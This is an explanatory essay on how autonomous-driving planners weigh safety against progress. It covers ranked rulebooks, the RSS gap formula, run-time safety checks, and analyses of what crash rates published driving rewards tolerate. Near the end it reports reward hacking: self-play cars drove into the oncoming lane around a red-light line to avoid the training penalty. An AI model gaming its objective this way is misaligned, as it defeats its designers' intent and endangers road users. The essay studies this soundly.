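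On average, ranking predicts people's choices no better than a weighted sum does, but the two differ in individual cases. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Both the weighted sum and the random forest rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, although 29 of 34 drivers disagreed. The rulebook prevents this error because no combination of lower rules can outweigh the top one.

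In one pair of trajectories, the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook chose the close pass because it ranked driving on the correct side higher. All 14 drivers who judged the pair preferred straying over the line. A weighted sum handles this trade-off between lane position and clearance easily. For the rulebook, Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

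The test included no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users never reacted to the car, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

Chang and colleagues later wrote a rulebook of 19 rules, sorted into groups, and tested it on the same answers. It agreed with the majority 80.9 per cent of the time. The result depended on how they measured violations as well as on the order of the rules. When they checked whether only the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed for 69 pairs and its agreement fell by two percentage points.

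### A limit on following distance

A planner that treats collisions as a hard limit needs a way to identify situations that are too dangerous before a crash happens. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a test for the company Mobileye, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it, and a rule against being surrounded would make it unable to drive on busy roads. RSS instead requires that the car never cause an accident.

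It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum gap to the car in front is

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

or zero if that is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula assumes the worst within set bounds. The front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the rear car keeps accelerating at a for its response time ρ, and it then brakes at b_r. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

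Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be about 43 m. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Rear car brakes at | Response time | Front car brakes at | Minimum gap |
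|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | stops instantly | 68.2 m |

With cars 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour at the 43 m gap and about 3,800 at the 14 m gap. But if a car keeping the shorter gap can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, in the worst case it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 42 km/h. RSS has no collision weight, but whoever sets its assumed braking rates and response time still decides how much road and time to give up for safety.

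Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the values. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the rule safer, but in the extreme case the self-driving car has to treat every moving vehicle as stationary, which would block normal traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project to choose values for safety measures from recordings of American drivers, so even a hard limit may be learned from people.

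RSS's advantage is that engineers can prove what follows from its assumptions. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start while the gap is unsafe. A rear-end collision can only begin with an unsafe gap, and the formula ensures that a car that responds this way stops in time. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a computer theorem prover to confirm the result for movement along the lane. The proof does not apply if the front car brakes harder than b_f.

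RSS also prevents one danger from offsetting another. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each surrounding vehicle and obeys the strictest. In a sum of clearance penalties, moving away from one vehicle can make up for moving closer to another.

Mobileye says that RSS forms the basis of its cars' driving policy. None of the five RSS rules requires a car to be in the middle of its lane or to point along it, so the planner still needs an objective to choose among the trajectories that the rules allow.

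### Checking a learned planner while it drives

Engineers can put the same kind of limit around a planner whose objective nobody can inspect. Hu and colleagues report that developers often use learned methods only to choose manoeuvres and keep a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a typical safety filter as having a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback that produces safe actions, and a mechanism that controls when the fallback takes over.

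*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier filter whose only fallback was a full stop, which could slow the car considerably even when the learned system had made no mistake. Its new safety layer first reports to the learned planner which limit the plan broke and requests another plan. It overrides the planner only if the second plan also fails.

The car follows a plan only if the plan has passed the safety check, and otherwise uses the fallback. This design is provably safe if the check never passes an unsafe plan, a safe fallback always exists, and the car stays within the conditions the safety layer was designed for. These assumptions are demanding. The safety layer finds obstacles by laser, and its detection guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum height. That height increases with distance, so the car also has to stay below a maximum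 speed.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives some of the clearest figures on what a run-time check costs. Its researchers added a check to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and tested it in simulation on routes with unusual hazards, such as animals crossing the road. When the check rejects all of the planner's trajectories, the car either brakes or, in the full version, tries a recovery manoeuvre such as reversing or driving round the obstacle. These are the results without retraining the planner:

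| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes | Interventions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | – |
| With check and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% | not reported |
| With better detection of road users | 0.050 | 74.0% | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% | 20.3 |

The basic check prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully because braking was often its best option. Better detection reduced collisions and improved route completion, but the check still intervened once every 18 m on average. Recovery manoeuvres reduced this to once every 49 m and got more cars to their destinations, but nearly tripled the number of collisions compared with braking. The designers had removed the trade-off between progress and collisions from the planner's objective, but they still had to make it in the fallback.

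The check also has its own scoring rule. It accepts a trajectory if a score adapted from Dauner and colleagues' planner is high enough and a few other conditions hold. The score covers collisions, time to collision and staying on the road, but also lane keeping and progress.

In the same study, a check based on RSS lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. The check's braking plan could replace the original plan only if it scored higher, so this wasn't a fair test of RSS as a hard limit. In one case, the check produced a braking plan as animals crossed the road, but the original plan scored higher and the car hit them.

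The full system has other drawbacks. On a second benchmark with realistic images, success rose from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent, but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. The system also relies on a large AI model that interprets images to choose the recovery manoeuvre. The model takes seconds to respond, so the car needs a safe way to wait.

A gentler design corrects the learned plan instead of replacing it. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) estimates whether the original planner can still recover and, if it can't, adjusts the speed and sideways position of its trajectory. In a recorded nuPlan scene where the original planner reached an unsafe state after 14.1 seconds, the correction was applied three times, and the original planner then finished the drive without further correction. This one example shows that a brief intervention can be enough,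 but not how often it is.

### The parked van under strict ranking

Ranked rules also have trouble with the parked van. Suppose the clearance rule requires one metre and ranks first, lane keeping ranks second and progress ranks last. Squeezing past leaves only 15 cm, so the first rule eliminates it. Crossing the centre line leaves a full metre but breaks the second rule. Stopping a couple of metres behind the van breaks neither, so the planner chooses it without comparing progress, and the car waits indefinitely.

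Swapping the top two rules doesn't help, because a stationary car satisfies both:

| Order of the rules, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Clearance, lane keeping, progress | Waits |
| Lane keeping, clearance, progress | Waits |
| Progress, clearance, lane keeping | Crosses the centre line |
| Progress, lane keeping, clearance | Squeezes past |

With the weighted sum, the car waited only when the weight on closeness to the van was above 21.4. If the objectives are strictly ranked with progress last, the length of the delay doesn't affect whether the car waits.

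Uncertainty makes this worse. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a car approaching pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step or fall into the road. If the top rule were to minimize the probability of hitting someone, the car would have to slow down for even the smallest reduction in that probability. The rule therefore needs a threshold below which risks don't count.

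Censi and colleagues avoid the endless wait behind a parked van by ranking their rule against blockage above both clearance and lane keeping. A rule against collisions can still rank higher, so the car waits for oncoming traffic to clear before it passes. But a high-ranking rule against blockage also applies in a queue at a red light, where crossing the centre line would be wrong, so the rulebook needs to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic.

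### Exceptions, tolerances and re-ranking

Supporters of ranked rules can deal with such cases in several ways, such as by writing exceptions. A rule might let the car cross the centre line if a parked vehicle blocks its lane and the oncoming lane is clear. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) found support for this among experts, who regarded safety as non-negotiable but thought that a car could depart from traffic law in carefully limited ways when a more important value required it. However, each exception needs its own definitions, such as how long a vehicle must be stationary before it counts as parked and how far ahead the oncoming lane must be clear.

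They can also allow tolerances, as Helou and colleagues suggest. In the van example, crossing puts the car 0.7 m over the centre line. If the lane rule ignores anything up to 0.8 m, crossing and waiting tie on the top two rules, progress breaks the tie and the car crosses. With a tolerance of 0.6 m, it waits for ever. The tolerance now decides whether the car crosses, as the weight did before, and how to choose it is no more obvious. The Mercedes that got stuck behind a delivery van in 2013 had a limit of one metre.

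Tolerances can make the ranking of trajectories circular. Suppose the lane rule ignores any difference of less than half a metre between two trajectories, and three trajectories cross the line by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m, each making more progress than the one before. The second ranks above the first and the third above the second, because the lane rule ignores differences of 0.4 m and progress decides. But the first ranks above the third, because a difference of 0.8 m counts, so there is no best trajectory. Ignoring all violations below a fixed limit avoids the cycle, but makes behaviour change suddenly at the limit.

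The third option is to change the order to suit the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest ranking progress above road rules for an ambulance on duty, and giving clearance more priority when a car's brakes are weak. They also used software to re-rank the groups for each situation in Helou's data, with safety-critical rules fixed at the top. This raised agreement with the majority from about 81 to 86 per cent. Because each order was fitted to people's answers about that same situation, 86 per cent is the best that re-ranking could achieve on these data and doesn't predict agreement in new situations.

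In one of these situations, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The original order favoured changing lanes to restore the clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Re-ranking fixed this case, but a car on the road would have to recognize such a situation before it could use the right order. The language-model planner described earlier relied on a similar switch and crashed when the description of the scene was wrong.

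Ranking becomes less simple, and so less attractive, as the number of rules grows. A full order for 14 rules involves 91 pairwise comparisons. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in use, but estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, which means 19,900 comparisons. Grouping the rules reduces the work, and they expected about a dozen ranked groups to be enough. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this on a small scale, with clearance from parked vehicles at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit sharing second place, and comfort last. But engineers still have to decide how to order the rules within each group, and where rules share a rank, they may end up adding them together with weights.

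## Do the terms and weights express an acceptable level of risk?

An objective that rewards progress and penalizes collisions also sets how many crashes a given amount of progress can offset, though designers rarely calculate this number. Knox and colleagues calculated it for published driving rewards (preprint 2021, journal version 2023). None of the rewards they could test required driving to be safer than a drunk teenager's.

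The survey covered 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning, which trains a car by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ten were examined in detail, and their authors were asked for missing information because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, time step, discounting and the events that end a drive. The findings describe older practice, but almost all of the tests can be applied to any objective, including a learned one.

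### The eight checks

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward has a flaw. Failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Papers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for habits instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that this does no harm | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse gets a higher score | 7 of 9 |
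| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained cars earn reward by doing something unwanted | no blatant cases |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove acceptably | 8 of 8 who described their process |
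| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

One of the ten papers drops out of the second and third checks because its simulated cars could not collide.

Reward shaping speeds up learning. An untrained car almost never reaches its destination, so it learns very little from a reward for arriving, whereas a reward for staying near the lane centre gives it feedback at every step. But maximizing these extra rewards may not produce the best driving. For example, one of the surveyed rewards penalizes every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

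Designers can make shaping harmless. The best-known method rewards the car for moving towards a helpful state and deducts the same amount for moving away. At one point per metre from the lane centre, a car that swerves 1.5 m around something and then returns loses 1.5 points and gets them back. An ordinary lane-centre penalty deducts points for every moment off centre and never returns them. Eight of the ten papers in the detailed group clearly used shaping. None of the eight included a guarantee that the shaping was harmless, or even separated the hints from the outcomes.

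Outcomes can be hard to define too. If the reward for progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes.

They object to trial and error because it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. A designer might stop adjusting the reward once the car drives well after a short training run, then train the final version for much longer and use it on different roads. Nobody would have checked what the reward encourages under those conditions.

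### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other never leaves its parking place. They presumed anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.

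The usual cause is a reward that builds up with time. In a 2019 reward for driving round a roundabout, a car going at 5 m/s earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 points for a collision. About 0.2 seconds of driving is therefore enough to offset the collision penalty.

The third check looks for the indifference point, which is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If p is the share of trips that succeed, and every other trip ends in a crash halfway, the two are equal when

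p × (score for success) + (1 − p) × (score for crash) = score for parking

Solving this for the number of successful trips per crash gives

p / (1 − p) = (parking − crash) / (success − parking)

The car also covers half a route on each trip that ends in a crash, so

km per collision = route length × [(parking − crash) / (success − parking) + 0.5]

The strictest reward in the survey came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds. On its 40 m routes, success scores about −31, parking −120 and a crash −2,342. Driving and parking therefore score the same at 25.1 successful trips per crash, or one collision every 1.02 km. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better than a parked one, even though its crash rate would be about 2,000 times the study's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The study's appendix prints the crash score as −516, which leaves out the effect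 of speed, but its final figure includes it.

The only other reward that ranked parking above crashing was for turning left at a junction, and its indifference point was one collision every 0.11 km, or every 5.6 turns. This reward slightly penalizes each time step, so the score for parking depends on how long the simulation runs. Knox and colleagues used a limit of 20 seconds. With the same weights and the 60 seconds that the original paper allowed at junctions with blocked views, the indifference point becomes one collision every 2.4 turns, which is more than twice the crash rate.

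One crash in six turns is unacceptable at any junction. A person's average over all roads is still a harsh standard for a 20 m turn, because junctions are more dangerous than most of a journey. The same numbers also determine how much risk the car accepts to save time during a trip, so they matter even if the passenger has already made the choice between driving and staying parked.

### The same test on newer rewards

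Sisask and colleagues do not report an indifference point for the reward they used in Tartu, but their published terms are enough to calculate one. A route has up to eight waypoints, worth 0.25 each and spaced about five seconds apart, so a full route covers about 0.4 km at 10 m/s and scores 2. With the strictest collision weight, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2, so a car that crashes halfway scores 1 − 2 = −1. A parked car scores 0. Driving and parking therefore have the same expected score when the probability of completing the route is 1/3, or one success for every two crashes. The successful trip covers 0.4 km and the two crashed trips cover 0.2 km each, which gives one collision per 0.4 km.

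This calculation leaves out discounting and the small terms for lane position, heading, movement and comfort. Including the first three terms at their largest coefficients lowers the result to about 0.39 km for a smooth drive, and discounting at Gigaflow's rate changes it by about 1 per cent. Speed has a larger effect, because at 20 m/s the route is twice as long and the crash penalty is 3, which gives one collision per 1.2 km.

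That is the reward's most cautious setting. At 10 m/s, a simulated driver scores higher for crashing halfway than for staying parked if its random collision coefficient is below 0.5, so half of the training traffic fails the second check by design.

Other recent rewards give similar results. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a car 100 points for getting through a junction and takes away 50 for a collision. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-play policies, gives 1 point for reaching a goal and, at its strictest, takes away 4 for a collision at 10 m/s.

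Two papers that cite the survey redesign the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that rams a stationary obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. It removes the penalty for running out of time and adds a term for risky closeness to other vehicles. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) drops most of the reward shaping. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route and loses 1 point for a collision, which also ends the drive.

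The table applies the formula to all of these rewards and to the one that Cornelisse and colleagues used. The rows from 2025 and 2026 include only the main terms and assume one goal per route.

| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Parking | Routes per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −31 | −2,342 | −120 | 25.6 |
| Left turn at a junction, 2018 | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 5.6 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | 1 | −4 | 0 | 4.5 |
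| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025 | 50 | −50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sisask and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 49 | 0 | none: crashing beats parking |

The newer rewards are no stricter than the old ones, and neither redesign passes the test. The figure for Abouelazm and colleagues is generous, because it assumes a crash at top speed and omits their reward for progress and their penalty for being slow, both of which make parking less attractive. The American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km equals one crash in roughly two million routes of 0.4 km. The Tartu reward's penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 2. It would have to be about 4.1 million to put the indifference point at the American average.

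### Why designers keep the penalty small

A penalty of that size would make learning very difficult. A planner that crashes every few hundred metres early in training would score far better by not moving, so it would learn to stay still and never get the driving practice it needs. Jaeger and colleagues say they keep the collision penalty small for this reason.

*DriveMind* (2025) compared several published rewards and found that cars trained only with a collision penalty barely moved. A reward with large safety penalties often produced overcautious driving.

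Knox and colleagues expected this objection. They reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the amount of risk people find acceptable does not. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it in stages to its proper value. Similarly, *CORAL* (2026) leaves red lights out of its reward in the first stage of training and then phases in a large penalty for running them. But raising a penalty gradually does not help anyone choose its final value, and the final values in *CORAL* were set by hand.

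### Why cars trained on these rewards can still drive safely

Under the Tartu reward, driving scores higher than parking even with a crash every 0.4 km, yet a policy trained on Gigaflow's very similar reward went more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator. Both results are possible because the indifference point describes the worst driving that still scores as well as parking, whereas training searches for the driving that scores best. If a car can avoid a crash without losing any progress, the best-scoring policy avoids it however small the penalty is. For example, if braking half a second earlier prevents a collision and the car still reaches its next waypoint, braking earlier scores higher whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1,000.

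Jaeger and colleagues' results support this. Their reward has the worst risk tolerance in the table, but in CARLA their planner had 85 per cent fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach, an earlier planner with a more elaborate reward. Their planner was also trained on 30 times as much data, so the reward doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The weights start to matter when driving more safely means giving up some other reward. Jaeger and colleagues saw this when they moved their method to nuPlan, where a car could complete its route before the simulation ended and then lose no reward by crashing. The trained planners drove aggressively, putting short-term progress ahead of avoiding collisions. The researchers fixed this by adding a small reward for every moment the car survives.

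Real roads contain both kinds of situation. On a clear road, keeping a safe distance barely slows the car. But a driver who cannot see round a corner has to choose between going slower and accepting more risk, and no speed makes the risk zero. Merging into dense traffic and turning across it involve the same choice.

A calculation with the Tartu reward shows how much the weight can matter in such a place. Suppose a car is halfway along its route at 10 m/s when it comes to a van that hides a driveway. Slowing to 5 m/s for 20 m takes two extra seconds and would prevent a collision with any car that pulls out. If rewards lose value over time at Gigaflow's rate, the delay reduces the total reward by about 0.0067. A crash reduces it by 3, through the penalty of 2 and the lost reward for the four remaining waypoints. Counting only these terms, slowing down increases the expected reward only if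 the chance of a car pulling out is above about one in 450. Most drivers would want the car to slow down for a much smaller risk.

Cars rarely face this choice in self-play with exact positions, because the policy knows where every nearby vehicle is. Sisask and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes perfect observation and say that practical training will have to include hidden objects and detection errors. Nothing in their reward encouraged the car to give way, and their tests at pedestrian crossings already show a conflict between progress and courtesy. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39 per cent. When the pedestrian walked across, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind the person in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent.

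Most of the distance a car drives is probably in situations where it can avoid collisions with little delay, but situations where driving safely takes longer probably account for much more of the danger. A low crash rate in simulation therefore shows that the car avoids collisions well when doing so causes little delay, but it is weak evidence that the collision weight is right.

### Is keeping to the lane an outcome or a habit?

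Knox and colleagues class penalties for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes and overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping, because they think a reward should measure only results and keeping to a lane is a means of driving well. But they also list obeying the law among the outcomes a reward should include, and crossing a solid line is illegal in many places even if nobody gets hurt. They acknowledge this difficulty in one case, saying that a reward for using the right-hand lane might count as an outcome because some American states require drivers to keep right except when passing.

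Two of the surveyed rewards have lane terms that can go badly wrong. One is in CIRL, a 2018 method that subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. It also subtracts 100 for overlapping the oncoming lane, but Knox and colleagues count this penalty every tenth of a second, so one second in that lane loses 1,000 points. On these two terms alone, hitting the pedestrian scores higher than swerving. Swerving would usually still score higher overall, because a collision ends the drive and loses up to 600 points of speed reward for every remaining second. But with less than about 1.5 seconds of the drive left, hitting the pedestrian scores higher.

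The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is even more lopsided. In Knox and colleagues' reading, which puts damage on a scale from 0 to 1, it penalizes driving entirely in the other lane 100,000 times as heavily as a collision that destroys the car.

There are also good reasons to keep a lane term. Jaeger and colleagues removed almost every other term but kept a penalty for distance from the lane centre. Without it, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole road. Other drivers rely on cars to stay in their lanes, and a simulator may not include the confusion that a wandering car would cause. In nuPlan, the researchers had to let the car move half a metre off centre without penalty because cars are often parked at the side of the road.

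They also resolve part of the dispute by multiplying the car's progress by a factor, rather than subtracting points. The factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking. A car that spends 20 m of a 1 km route in the oncoming lane loses 2 of its 100 points. If it crashes halfway, it loses 51. A swerve can lose the car at most the progress it makes while off centre, so unless the route is nearly over, the lane term cannot make a crash score higher than a swerve.

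When designers do add the terms together, lane keeping and clearance can work against each other. Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars with three versions of their reward and tested them at junctions without traffic lights:

| Terms in the reward | Collisions, lighter traffic | Left the road, lighter traffic | Collisions, dense traffic | Left the road, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and traffic rules | 42.5% | 23.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
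| Also lane keeping, target speed and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Also closeness to other vehicles | 19.6% | 7.3% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

In dense traffic, the lane-keeping version stopped cars from leaving the road but did not reduce collisions. Adding the closeness term, which uses safe distances adapted from RSS, prevented more than a third of the collisions, but about one car in eight left the road. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. The share of cars that completed the route rose from 36.3 to 48.4 per cent, but the figures do not show how many of the cars that left the road were avoiding a crash. These failure rates are very high, so the results are better evidence that the terms conflict than that the balance is right.

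The disagreement shrinks if designers separate lateral offset from lane-boundary distance. Being 20 cm from the lane centre harms nobody, so a penalty for it is shaping. Crossing into another lane can break the law and endanger other people, so a penalty for it measures an outcome, as long as it is smaller than the penalty for a serious collision. The same distinction applies to heading. Driving against the traffic is an outcome people want to prevent, whereas a heading error of five degrees matters only because of where it takes the car. Rewards for heading alignment remain common, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

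### Choosing the weights deliberately

Tuning by trial and error has continued since the survey. *Vehicle-Dynamics-Aware Motion Planning for Pothole-Hazard Mitigation* (2026) describes its weights as empirically tuned so that the penalties for delay, rear-end risk, discomfort and damage are similar in size in a typical encounter. This makes the weights easier to compare, but it does not establish how much rear-end risk is acceptable to avoid a damaged wheel.

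Software can now tune the weights, which saves labour, but it still works by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward based on the results. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

A more principled approach is to estimate how much harm a collision would do, so that scraping a bollard doesn't count the same as hitting a pedestrian. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, which depends on the change in speed. It calculates risk separately for the car and for the other road user, and scores each planned trajectory by its riskiest moment. Designers still have to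 decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of harm.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already do this for deaths, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one at $11.6 million. In the hidden driveway example, if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the two-second delay costs about 1.1 cents. If one such crash in a hundred is fatal, slowing down is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above about one in ten million, compared with one in 450 under the Tartu reward. Adding the cost of injuries and repairs would lower the first threshold further.

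Some outcomes are hard to price. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and that there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A passenger's fear when the car brakes late is even harder to value. But a regulator or a member of the public can dispute an explicit price for a death much more easily than a collision weight of 1 and a waypoint worth 0.25.

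*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sum with a policy that learns a separate estimate for each objective and compares possible actions on the most important one first. With strict ranking, there would be no crash rate at which driving and parking were equally good. But strict ranking could leave the car stationary, especially because the learned estimates are noisy, so the policy treats small differences on an objective as ties. For collisions, the tolerance for ties determines how much extra risk the car will ignore.

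## What happens when a planner is optimised hard against an imperfect objective

In the Tartu study, some cars trained by self-play learned to get past a red light by driving round it. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane, and the reward penalizes a car for touching the line while it is red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations from their CARLA tests. In about 16 per cent of them, the car had moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and entered the junction without triggering the training penalty. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the objective as written while doing what its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues had found no blatant case of it in the older rewards they surveyed.

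Every reward coefficient was at its maximum in these tests, so crossing the red line reduces the reward by 1. Driving against the direction of a lane reduces it by about 0.025 per 0.1-second step, or 0.25 a second. A detour of less than 4 seconds therefore loses less reward than crossing the line. This assumes that the software measures heading relative to the lane the car is in. If it uses the lane the car has just left, the car loses only the lane-centre penalty, about 0.09 a second at 3.5 m from the centre, and a detour of up to about 11 seconds loses less than crossing the line.

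The car could also wait for the light to turn green. With discounting as slow as Gigaflow's, a ten-second wait reduces a full route's reward of 2 by about 0.07, as much as the car loses by driving the wrong way for a quarter of a second, so a well-trained policy should wait. If rewards instead lose 1 per cent of their value at every 0.1-second step, the same wait reduces the reward by 63 per cent. Sisask and colleagues remark that Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights under a very similar penalty, and slow discounting may be part of the reason.

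In the other 84 per cent of violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The rule used in training allowed this, but CARLA also counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction at that moment.

### Hitting the road edge

Sisask and colleagues also looked at 56 failures in Waymax and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appears in front of the car or inside it | 20% |
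| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
| The car turns away from a nearby edge and its rear end hits the edge | 14% |
| A vehicle in front or coming from the side brakes, and the car hits it | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| The car enters another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hits it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The largest group of failures results mostly from flaws in the test. Hitting the road edge is the most common failure that the policy could have avoided, and the two kinds together make up 32 per cent of the total.

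A car that hits the edge loses reward, so these failures aren't reward hacking. The Tartu reward has no term for closeness to the edge, and its penalty for being off centre is small, at most 0.024 a second for a car 1 m from the lane centre. The gap the policy learned to leave in simulated Tartu was sometimes too small in Waymax. A lane-boundary penalty that rises as the gap closes would give the policy feedback before contact, though engineers would have to choose how steeply it rises.

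The rear-end strikes show that the planner has to measure that gap from the car's whole outline, as with the parked van. When a car steers sharply to the left, the bodywork behind its rear axle swings to the right. For a car 1.8 m wide with 1 m of bodywork behind the axle, turning on a radius of 3.6 m, the rear corner moves out by about 11 cm, even though the car's heading already points away from the edge.

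### Benchmark scores as training targets

Many researchers now train planners on the same scores that benchmarks use to rank them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a common choice for planners that first learn by imitation and then improve by reinforcement learning. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the score for the first version of NAVSIM:

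score = no at-fault collision × on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The first two terms are essentially pass-or-fail, so failing either one brings the score to zero. The software simulates the planner's single four-second plan among vehicles that replay their recorded paths. It measures progress relative to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, according to *FlowR2A* (2026), which uses the score both to build its reward and to test the result. NAVSIM's second version also multiplies by terms for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping to the average. The nuPlan score similarly multiplies terms for at-fault collisions, the drivable area, driving direction and making some progress by a weighted average of the remaining terms.

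Multiplication stops progress from making up for a crash within a scene, but the benchmark's averaging over thousands of scenes brings the trade-off back. Suppose one planner gets 0.8 for progress and full marks for everything else, so it scores 0.917 in every scene. A second planner gets 0.9 for progress and scores 0.958 in every scene where it doesn't crash. Their averages are equal if the second planner has an at-fault collision in one scene out of 23, or about once every minute and a half of driving.

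Published results show the same exchange on a smaller scale. These are NAVSIM scores that Xiaomi reports in *DriveZero* for its camera-based planner, for a version trained on extra simulated scenes (DriveZero-Scale), and for two comparisons:

| Driver | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
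| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |

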